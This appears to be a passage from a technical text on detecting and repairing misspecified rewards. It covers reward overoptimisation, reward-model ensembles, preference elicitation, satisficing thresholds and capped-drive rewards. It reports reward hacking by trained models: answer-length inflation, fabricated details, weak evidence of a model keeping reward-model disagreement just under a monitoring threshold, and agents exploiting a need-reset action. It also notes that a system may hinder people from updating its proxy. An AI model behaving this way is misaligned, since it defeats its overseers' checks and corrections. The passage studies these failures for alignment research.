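Language models have no short list of attributes, so researchers often use a single number, the KL divergence, to measure how far the probabilities of a model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. In best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for two answers and 5.9 for a thousand. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain in reward. A threshold that suits best-of-n would therefore raise false alarms with reinforcement learning.

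An attribute can go out of range even when the KL divergence is small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that small models, and models held close to their starting point, extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length. Designers should therefore track length separately.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the average answer grew from 218 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 847 during training. The reward model had learned from answers that the language models wrote before this training, so a monitor comparing new answer lengths with those in the reward model's data would have raised an alarm. Wang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with 30 per cent of the reward gain that their separate measure of quality did not support. Quality rose slightly with length in one family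 of models and fell in the other, so the alarm is a reason to ask new questions but doesn't by itself show that the assumption is false.

### Reward rises while judgements fall

A more direct sign is that the proxy reward keeps rising while people's judgements of new outcomes get worse. Gao and colleagues published the best-known measurement of this pattern in 2022. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

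The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and is back to zero when d is 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their curves turned down later.

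A gap between proxy and gold scores is weaker evidence of a false assumption than a fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so every 2 points of proxy reward bring only 1 point of quality, but quality never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the proxy failing outside its training range.

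Newer experiments show that a designer who waits for a fall may wait too long. Wang and colleagues measured

unsupported share = 1 − (gain in quality / gain in proxy reward),

using two larger reward models to measure quality. By the end of training this share was between 41 and 66 per cent, but quality had levelled off without falling much. They attribute the plateau to a penalty on KL divergence. In one run, the share rose from 7 per cent at step 50 to 39 per cent at step 600. Simple normal noise would have kept it constant, so the rise suggests that the proxy was becoming less reliable as the model changed.

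The averages also hid serious changes in behaviour. When Wang and colleagues asked about studies, towns and companies that don't exist, models trained on one proxy invented details 97 to 100 per cent of the time, up from 83 to 95 per cent before training. Models trained on the other left 67 to 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10 to 21 per cent. Designers should therefore read some outputs as well as average the scores. The trained models all had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and other models judged their answers.

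Quality can also fall very early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward for a model trained on legal questions rose from −0.35 at step 15 to −0.09 at step 45, while the model's accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, the model used many more citations and much more legal jargon, and its accuracy on a set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training.

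Small samples make false alarms likely. The legal model gave only five fewer correct answers at step 30 than at step 15, which could easily be chance. If people initially prefer the system's outputs to a fixed alternative 60 per cent of the time, about 385 judgements at each of two checkpoints give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 50 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall to 55 per cent takes about 1,530 at each. The prompts and the group of judges should stay the same, since a change in either can look like a change in quality.

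Even a real fall may be temporary. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Some errors in the proxy, such as overrating every answer by the same amount, do no harm.

Frequent checks seem to work better than rare ones. During training, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the quality score for a random share of answers, and applied a penalty when the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. They made the penalty larger when checks were rarer, to keep the expected penalty constant. Without checks, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66.6 per cent of the time. Checking 2 per cent of answers raised this only to 67.2 per cent, while checking 20 per cent raised it to 71.4 per cent.

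The number of comparisons also limits how far it is worth optimising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simple model in which the qualities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the gain in quality is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons support a K of about 5.3, and a million support about 9.9. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit on quality by only 37 per cent.

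Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best quality reached grew roughly with √(log M), as predicted, although log M fitted the smallest proxy's results about as well. The formula gives an upper limit for any learner in the theoretical model, so a learner with a false assumption may have to stop much earlier.

### Corrections that no weights explain

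People often correct a system while it works, and their corrections can reveal an attribute that its reward lacks. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot estimate how well its best available reward explained what a person did. The robot assumes that a person chooses path x with probability proportional to

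exp(−β × cost of x),

where the cost is a weighted sum of known features. A high β means that the person reliably picks low-cost paths, and a β of zero means that they pick at random. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it together with the weights. The weights have a fixed overall size, because otherwise doubling them would have the same effect as doubling β.

Suppose there are three paths, and one setting of the weights gives them costs of 0, 1 and 2. If the person takes the path with cost 0, the probability of that choice is 95 per cent when β is 3 and 33 per cent when β is 0, so the choice supports a high β. If the person takes the path with cost 1, the probability is 5 per cent when β is 3 and 33 per cent when β is 0, and β = 0 fits the choice best. If β comes out low for every setting of the weights, none of them explains the person's behaviour, and a feature is probably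 missing.

Twelve people each guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with a high β. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for all weights.

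The method missed some violations. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. The method also nearly raised a false alarm when people tried to keep the cup near the table. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal movement was to lower the cup immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. Single demonstrations therefore looked poorly explained, although all 12 together yielded the right weights.

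Corrections need a faster calculation, because the robot has to respond while it moves. Bobu and colleagues compared each push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate of β is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two forces. If the only known feature is height above the table, a push of 3 units down and 1 sideways has a squared force of 3² + 1² = 10. The smallest equivalent push is 3 units down, with a squared force of 9, so the difference is 1. For a push of 3 down and 4 sideways, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16, so the estimate of β is one sixteenth as large. In a study with 12 other people, β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature they were correcting.

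Twelve people then corrected the robot while it learned. An ordinary learner treated every correction as evidence about the weights of the features it knew about, while the new one learned less from corrections those features could not explain. When the relevant feature was missing, the new learner ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour, and participants reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes. When the feature was present, the two learners did equally well.

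The new learner avoids drawing the wrong lesson, but it doesn't discover the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot should stop and ask when β is below a threshold for all weights, and the person could then teach the feature with feature traces. A low β can also mean the person is careless. Careless corrections should vary in direction, while a missing feature should make people push the same way in similar situations. β is also a weaker sign of a missing feature when the reward is flexible, such as a large neural network, because some setting of the network's weights can explain almost any single correction. Only a large and varied set of corrections would then reveal the problem.

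### Reward models that agree and are wrong

Designers often train several reward models on the same data and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This works when the models make different mistakes. But suppose five linear models learn from different samples of the user's answers about portions of 1 to 4 units, and their slopes range from 0.95 to 1.05. For 12 units they closely agree, predicting between 10.45 and 11.55 points, although the user who dislikes the tray rates it at −5.

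Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how this happens in general. Suppose there are J models, each with an error variance of σ², and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Then

variance of the average's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

provided that the models' scores share the same scale and zero point. For four models with σ² = 1:

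| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

As the models' errors become more alike, the models disagree less but their average becomes less accurate. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If all five models score the tray at about 11 points, it could be worth 11 and the models nearly right, or it could be worth −5 and each model about 16 points too high. Only outside evidence, such as the user's reaction, can distinguish the two cases.

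Adding more models of the same kind doesn't remove a bias they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of such models grows, a system trained on it converges to the system that optimises their biased average. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real reward models, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Averaging still helped somewhat when five models chose among answers to maths problems. Their average picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did.

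Disagreement also causes false alarms, because models may use different scales, or their errors may cancel out in the average. Wang and colleagues used disagreement between two reward models to decide which answers to check during training. Per check, this was no better than choosing answers at random. The disagreement threshold was meant to select 5 per cent of answers, but it selected 8.2 per cent as the language model changed. They also found weak evidence that the language model had learned to keep disagreement just below the threshold.

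Adding a reward model with a different assumption would be more useful for the meal planner. A model that allows utility to fall beyond 4 units would fit the same answers and could differ from the linear models by as much as 16 points at 12 units.

### Training on a simple reward

Another way to test an assumption is to write it as a simple reward, train a system on it, and see whether an independent measure of quality rises steadily. Kim and Seo (2024) did this in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*. Their first reward was the number of words divided by 100, which encodes the assumption that longer is always better. They then multiplied it by a penalty for repetition and by a measure of relevance to the question. A final version kept this product for open-ended questions but rewarded factual answers for matching a reference answer, regardless of length.

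Every 500 steps, Kim and Seo scored the model's answers to 805 prompts with a separate reward model of 34 billion parameters. The table gives the rank correlation between this score and the training reward across checkpoints. The correlation is 1 if the score always rises when the training reward rises, and −1 if the score always falls when the training reward rises.

| Training reward | First dataset | Second dataset |
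|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × repetition penalty | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × repetition penalty × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Different rewards for open and factual questions | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With length alone as the reward, the independent score improved for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of the 5,000. Kim and Seo note that an earlier study found that rewarding length worked, but it had stopped after at most 400 steps. A trial that short would not have revealed the false assumption. They also found that multiplying the features worked better than adding them. This makes sense if extra length is valuable only in a relevant answer, which adding the features can't capture.

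The result depends on which independent measure is used. When GPT-4 judged answers on one benchmark, it preferred the length-trained model's answers to the original model's 67.5 per cent of the time, even though the other score had fallen sharply. A measure that shares the assumption can therefore miss the failure. A plateau can also cause a false alarm. In longer runs with the final reward, the independent score levelled off and fluctuated, which lowers the correlation even if quality has merely stopped improving.

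### After an alarm

When one of these signs appears, the designer should first stop the optimisation and return to the last version that people judged good. For the meal planner, limiting portions to 4 units while the assistant asks more questions may be enough.

The assistant should then ask about the edge of the range. If utility falls by 1 point per unit above 4, the user will choose 4 units over 12 more than 99.9 per cent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. One answer is therefore almost conclusive evidence that utility declines, but it doesn't show where the decline begins. A user whose ideal portion was 7 units would probably give the same answer, so the assistant should also ask about portions between 4 and 12.

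In language models, the new questions should isolate whatever the system has started to exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Pairs of answers that differ only in an apology would test for this directly. The paper instead proposes a reward model that keeps adapting as the language model's internal state changes, so that the language model can't exploit a fixed pattern.

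The last step is to refit the reward and resume. Gao and colleagues predict that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, a third round adds 0.41βd, and a fourth adds 0.29βd. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on updated human feedback slows the decline, but the gains shrink with each round.

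Refitting also fails if the reward keeps the shape that caused the problem. Refitting a linear reward to the user's dislike of 12 units can only lower its slope everywhere, which makes its predictions worse for portions of 1 to 4 units, where they had been right.

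## Replacing a false assumption with a weaker one

The user who dislikes catering trays needs a reward that can fall when portions get too large. A linear reward has only one number for portion size, its slope. Adding two more, the portion at which utility peaks and the rate at which it falls afterwards, lets the reward fit both the gain of 1 point per unit up to 4 units and the loss of 1 point per unit beyond. The designer can still make some assumptions about portion size and leave the treatment of money saved unchanged. Removing a restriction means asking the user more questions, so it makes sense to remove only the part that failed.

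### One best amount

A person's preferences over an ordered set of options are single-peaked if there is one best option and, on each side of it, the person prefers the closer of any two options. Monotonicity is the special case in which the best option is the highest.

Suppose the assistant offers ten portions, from 1 to 10 units. Without any assumption, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings. If preferences are single-peaked, the worst portion must be either 1 or 10, the next worst must be at one end of the remaining nine, and so on. This gives two possibilities at each of nine steps, or 2⁹ = 512 rankings. Identifying the ranking therefore takes at least nine yes/no answers in the worst case, compared with at least 22 when any ranking is possible and none when more is always better.

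Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, gives a method that comes close to this minimum. It first finds the peak by comparing neighbours. If a user whose favourite portion is 4 units prefers 5 to 6, the peak is at 5 or below. Preferring 4 to 3 then puts it at 4 or 5, and preferring 4 to 5 settles it. The second-best portion must be next to the peak, so one question (3 or 5?) identifies it. Each further question compares the next portion down with the next one up, until one end of the scale is reached and the rest of the ranking follows. For m options the method takes at most

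m − 2 + ⌈log₂ m⌉

comparisons, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 12 for ten options. An assistant that only wants to serve the best portion can stop after finding the peak, which takes at most four.

The assumption also limits how far the assistant has to explore. If the user prefers 4 units to 5, every portion above 5 must be worse still, so the assistant can reject the 12-unit tray without asking about it.

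The method requires a known order of the options. The order is obvious for portion sizes but not for dishes, which might run from mild to spicy or from light to heavy. If the order is unknown, the assumption doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed for the first person, because any ranking is single-peaked in some order. Conitzer shows that once the learner has one person's complete ranking, it can find anyone else's with at most 4m − 6 comparisons, provided that both people's preferences are single-peaked in the same order. In simulations, the average was about 3m.

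For ten options this guarantee doesn't help, because its limit is 34 comparisons, while merge sort, a standard sorting method that assumes nothing about preferences, never needs more than 25. It helps with longer lists. For 100 options the limit is 394, whereas sorting arbitrary rankings takes at least 525 comparisons in the worst case. Knowing the order would reduce the limit to 105.

A stronger assumption reduces the number of comparisons much further. Suppose each option has a known numerical position and the user prefers whichever option is nearer to an ideal amount. A user who picks 250 grams over 350 must then have an ideal below the midpoint, 300. Ten options have 45 midpoints, and the learner can use binary search on them, so it needs at most 2⌈log₂ m⌉ comparisons for m options, or eight for ten. But under this assumption, 50 grams too much is exactly as bad as 50 grams too little.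 Conitzer gives the example of a voter who wants a budget to be as large as possible up to 500 but would rather have no budget than 501. This voter's preferences are single-peaked but not determined by distance from an ideal.

Single-peakedness can also be false, since someone may like coffee hot or iced but not lukewarm. Conitzer knew of no study of how often voters' preferences are single-peaked, and considered the assumption more plausible for numerical choices such as budgets. The health study by Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues supports this, since almost all the students' rankings of durations were monotone or single-peaked. The method also assumes that the user makes no mistakes and is never indifferent. A user who finds every portion above 4 units equally excessive might answer "6" when asked to choose between 5 and 6, and the search for the peak would then continue in the wrong half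 of the scale.

### Sums over small groups

When two attributes interact, the designer can put them in a group and add up the groups. The result is a generalised additive model. Suppose tests show that portion size interacts with protein, and protein with variety, but nothing else interacts. The meal planner's utility is then

u(plan) = g₁(portion, protein) + g₂(protein, variety) + f₄(money saved) + f₅(time saved).

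Each group needs a table with one entry for every combination of its attributes' levels. The two pairs take 16 entries each and the two single attributes take four each, for a total of 40, compared with 20 for a plain sum and 1,024 for a model with no structure. The groups can overlap, as they do here on protein, but they have to stay small, because a group of three attributes takes 64 entries and a group of all five takes the full 1,024.

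The condition that justifies this model resembles the one for a plain sum. The user must be indifferent between any two gambles if every combination within each group is as likely under one gamble as under the other. This model can value a pair of shoes correctly, which a plain sum cannot, because one group can contain both shoes.

Overlapping groups make the questions harder to design. Suppose g₁ gives a large portion 10 points with low protein and 5 with high protein. The designer could subtract 5 from every low-protein entry of g₁, add 5 to every high-protein entry, and make the opposite changes in g₂. Every plan would keep the same utility, but g₁ would now give a large portion 5 points with low protein and 10 with high. An entry of g₁ therefore has no meaning by itself, so the designer can't sensibly ask the user for it.

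Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by fixing the neighbouring attributes. When the assistant asks about portion and protein, it holds variety at a reference level, because variety shares a group with protein, but it doesn't need to mention money or time. The user compares each combination with a gamble between the best and worst combinations in the group, as in the procedure for plain sums. To put the groups on a common scale, the assistant then needs at most two questions per group about whole plans, which makes eight here, or four if the reference plan is the worst one.

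Some table entries are redundant, and the designer can choose the zero point and the scale, so the user's answers have to determine 32 numbers, compared with 14 for a plain sum. At five yes/no comparisons per number, the assistant would need about 160 comparisons instead of 70 to learn the complete utility function. A good recommendation usually takes fewer.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested this on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible cars. Their model had 13 groups of at most five attributes and 378 numbers to learn. They drew simulated users at random and chose each question by how much they expected its answer to improve the recommendation. Fifty questions chosen this way reduced the shortfall from the best possible car by at least half, while 100 randomly chosen questions reduced it by 20 per cent at best.

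### Choosing the smallest possible loss

That method needs a probability for every utility function the user might have. If the designer has no basis for these probabilities, the assistant can instead choose the option that loses least in the worst remaining case. This rule is called minimax regret. Suppose two utility functions still fit the user's answers:

| Plan | Utility under the first function | Utility under the second function | Largest possible loss |
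|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 7 |

If the assistant recommends A and the second function is right, the user gets 2 points instead of the 9 that C would have given, a loss of 7. With B the loss is 3 whichever function is right, so the assistant recommends B, although B is not the best plan under either function. The assistant can then ask a question that distinguishes the two functions, or stop if a loss of 3 is acceptable.

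*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) applies this rule to grouped attributes. After each answer, the program finds the recommendation whose largest possible loss is smallest, and the rival option that could beat it by the most. It then asks about the entry that contributes most to the gap between them. In the car-rental problem, the largest possible loss fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Questions about a few attributes at a time produced most of this reduction, but only strategies that also asked about whole outcomes brought the loss to zero.

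The users in this test were also simulated, and their utilities were built to fit the assumed groups. Braziunas and Boutilier take the grouping as given, and their calculated maximum loss holds only if the grouping is right. If variety also interacts with money saved, the true utility function is not among the candidates, and the actual loss can exceed that maximum. The designer therefore also has to count the effort of finding the groups, which for the meal planner means testing ten pairs of attributes with enough repetition to detect weak interactions.

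### Rewards shaped like trees

A designer who doesn't know which attributes interact can use a tree-shaped reward and let the learner find out. Each branch tests whether an attribute reaches a threshold, and each final branch has its own reward. For example, a tree could first test whether the portion is at least 4 units and then, only for large portions, whether protein is high. A tree can represent a peak, a plateau or an interaction without the designer specifying it in advance.

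A tree's reward also stops changing with a feature beyond the highest threshold for that feature, while a linear reward keeps changing. If the highest threshold for portion size is 4 units, a tray of 12 gets the same reward as a portion of 4. In the earlier example, the tray would get 3 points instead of the linear reward's 11, but 3 is still too high for a user who rates the tray at −5.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned such trees from 600 to 620 comparisons, about an hour's work for a person. The four simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, driving a robot car to a goal and crossing a maze to reach food. When a program made the comparisons using each task's original reward, systems trained on the trees did as well as systems trained on that reward in two tasks and slightly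 worse in the other two.

With pooled answers from 62 people, the algorithm still worked on the pendulum and landing tasks but failed on the car and maze tasks. In most successful recordings the car had driven straight ahead, because it always started facing the same way and goals on that side were easier to reach. The tree therefore penalised leaving a narrow corridor, even when the goal was outside it. The algorithm had spread each recording's score evenly over all its steps, so it couldn't distinguish reaching the goal from whatever usually came before it. Bewley and Lecue could find the faulty branches by reading the tree, which would have been much harder with a neural network.

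### Good enough on some objectives

A linear reward for money saved gives the assistant a reason to earn £500 by reselling groceries when the user wants to save only £50. One remedy is to treat some objectives as requirements and maximise another. Among plans that save at least £50, the assistant could choose the one with the dinners the user likes best, so extra savings would not increase its reward. The economist Herbert Simon described this way of deciding in 1956 and called it satisficing.

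*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to language models with a method called SITAlign. It starts from an experiment on harmlessness, in which a reward model scored answers between −36 and 0 and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmless. More than 90 per cent of answers that scored −12 or higher passed. Raising the score above −12 brings little further benefit and may make answers less useful.

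To see the difference from a weighted sum, suppose a model can give one of three answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Harmlessness at least −12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −20 | −11 | no |
| B | 7 | −10 | −3 | yes |
| C | 4 | −2 | 2 | yes |

The sum favours C, while the threshold rule picks B, the most helpful answer that is harmless enough. A weighted sum would also pick B if harmlessness had a weight between 0.2 and 0.375, but the next question might need a different weight. SITAlign recalculates the weights as the model writes each token. An objective gets a weight of zero when the likely continuations already meet its threshold comfortably. The model needs no further training, so users can have different thresholds.

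The researchers compared SITAlign with a method that maximises a weighted combination of objectives, using GPT-4 as the judge. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was higher by 22.3 per cent with a threshold on harmlessness, and by about 10 per cent with a threshold on humour. But the other method scored higher on harmlessness and humour, so SITAlign gained helpfulness partly by giving up some of both. A comparison at equal harmlessness would show how much of the gain comes from the method itself. Raising the harmlessness threshold made answers less helpful, and beyond a certain point it hardly improved harmlessness.

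A designer can choose a threshold by asking few questions, but checking it takes about 140 judged answers if the pass rate is around 90 per cent and must be estimated to within 5 percentage points. SITAlign's thresholds also apply to the expected score over possible continuations, so a single answer can still score below a threshold.

The main objective is still unbounded, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether thresholds reduce over-optimisation. A designer who wants to limit resource acquisition should therefore put the threshold on money and maximise something that is naturally limited. Even then, the system may gather more money than the threshold requires, to be sure of meeting it, as with the capped reward and its backups.

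### A reward that falls as needs are met

Another remedy is to cap every part of the reward. A system can have needs that grow over time, like hunger, and earn reward only by relieving them. Once a need is satisfied, it yields no more reward until it returns. Such a reward seems safe from exploitation because no trick can earn more than a fixed total. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether this is enough to prevent exploitation.

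The main task was a small simulated room where an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent earned up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and slightly less the longer it took. It also had three needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need ranged from 0 to 1, started at 0.5 and rose a little at every step. The agent's drive, D, was the sum of the three squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step the agent earned the amount by which its drive fell, or lost the amount by which it rose. For example, picking up the key at the start removed one need and earned about 0.25.

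Over an episode of T steps, the rewards for satisfying needs add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

All the intermediate terms cancel. Since the drive can't be negative, the total can't exceed D₀, which is 0.75. This is still true if later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ, the total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_{T−1}) − γ^(T−1)D_T,

and everything after D₀ is subtracted.

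Metoyer then gave the agent an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Zero is a permitted value of the drive, so the limit still holds, and an agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 however often it resets its needs. For comparison, Metoyer computed solutions for 200 room layouts at the growth rates used with the reset, and on every layout some solution earned at least 1.46. The best plans found used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal.

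The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Metoyer trained 20 agents in each of four settings. Their needs grew either slowly or quickly, and they trained either with or without normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

| Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
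| 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, 71 of 80 agents solved the task when they couldn't reset their needs, compared with 2 of 80 when they could. In a second task, the numbers were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. All 20 agents also learned this task from the task reward alone, so adding needs that the agents could reset was worse than adding nothing.

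This outcome did not earn the most reward. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they earned 0.69 to 0.72 points, close to the limit for agents that don't solve the task but less than half of what the best solutions earned. The failure was therefore in learning. The agents' choices stayed nearly random, and when needs grew slowly they used the reset less often than an agent choosing at random would, so they hadn't simply learned to overuse it.

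Metoyer offers an explanation but didn't test it. An agent that acts at random in a 640-step episode presses the reset about 91 times, so its needs stay low and it already collects most of the available satisfaction. The frequent small rewards from resetting may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

Charging for each reset solved the problem. With slowly growing needs and normalisation on, the results were:

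| Cost per reset | Agents that solved the task | Share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Such a small penalty can work because an agent that solves the task gains little from resetting, since taking the key and opening the door already relieve two of its needs. In a simplified version of the room, the best plan stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer had predicted that at a penalty of 0.1 only about 3 of the 20 agents would solve the task. The experiment didn't test penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, and at 0.1 the agents learned more slowly than without a reset.

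The nine agents that failed without a reset were all in the setting with quickly growing needs and normalisation on. They had fallen into repeatedly picking up and dropping objects or opening and closing doors. In another set of runs, with needs that grew twice as fast, almost every agent did this, even though it left their needs for new views and open doors unmet and they lost points overall. No agent kept doing it in the second task. A designer therefore has to choose how fast needs return as well as how much satisfies them.

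The experiments cover two small tasks and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings, and the reset was always available. Agents with a different exploration setting might have escaped. The result still counts against relying on a limit alone. The designer also has to keep the system from changing how its needs are measured, or penalize it for doing so. A meal assistant that could mark "variety" as satisfied without changing the menu would have this kind of reset.

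### Changing the proxy as the world changes

Changing the shape of the reward doesn't help if the reward leaves out something important. To remedy this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose regular reviews at which the person updates the proxy to cover the attributes with the highest sensitivity and can also switch the system off.

Their guarantee that each update helps requires the person to list attributes and to specify how much each one is worth at its possible levels, with the unlisted attributes held at their current values.

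The guarantee also requires the listed attributes to be strictly more sensitive than the rest. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement both start at 1, so a proxy that can list only one of them has no guarantee even at the start. The system could raise revenue to 1.4 by cutting engagement to 0.2, which uses the same amount of attention but lowers the sum of revenue and engagement from 2 to 1.6.

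The faster a system changes the world, the more often someone also has to check it. Suppose the recommender raises revenue and engagement by 1 point each per month, at the expense of diversity and well-being. With monthly reviews, the person can stop it when all four attributes are at 5 and utility is 20. With reviews every three months, the person sees revenue and engagement at 4. Utility is then 19.7 and still most sensitive to those two attributes, so the person lets the system continue. By the next review, both have reached 7 and utility has fallen to 16.

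With four attributes, finding the two most sensitive takes four comparisons per review. The person compares the attributes in two pairs, then compares the two winners. The fourth comparison is between the loser of that round and the attribute that the overall winner beat first. Each time, the person judges whether a little more attention would do more good for one attribute or the other. Comparisons involving community well-being may be hard to make, and no one can compare an attribute that nobody has thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the system must not hinder the person from changing the proxy, though it may have a reason to do so if it benefits from its current reward.

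Some experimental evidence supports continued updating. Bewley and Lecue had one person teach the landing and maze tasks while the systems were learning. When they fixed the reward early, the lander learned to reach the ground but came down too fast and crashed, and the maze agent sometimes stopped just short of the food. In a second run, they spread the same number of answers over a longer part of training, so the person could react to the new behaviour, and the lander's reward came to penalise fast descents. Both systems ended up almost as good as those trained on the original rewards. The evidence is limited to one person and one run of each kind, but it suggests that the timing of the questions can matter as much as their number.

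The table lists the price of each replacement, using the examples above.

| Failure | Weaker structure | Added questions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | One best amount, worse on either side | For ten amounts, up to 4 to find the best or 12 for the full ranking | The person has two favourite amounts, or the best one was never offered |
| Interaction between known attributes | Sum over small groups | About 90 more comparisons for the meal planner, plus tests to find the groups | The grouping is wrong |
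| Interaction between unknown attributes | Tree-shaped reward | About 600 comparisons in total in Bewley and Lecue's tasks | The tree rewards what usually accompanies success |
| No ceiling on some objectives | Thresholds, with one objective maximised | About 140 judged answers to check each threshold | The main objective still has no ceiling |
| No ceiling on any objective | Reward that falls as needs are met | Up to 4 to find the right amount of each need among ten, plus questions about how fast it returns | The system satisfies the measurement and never learns the task |
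| Omitted attribute | Regular updates of the proxy | 4 per review with four attributes | Reviews come too late, or nobody has thought of the attribute |
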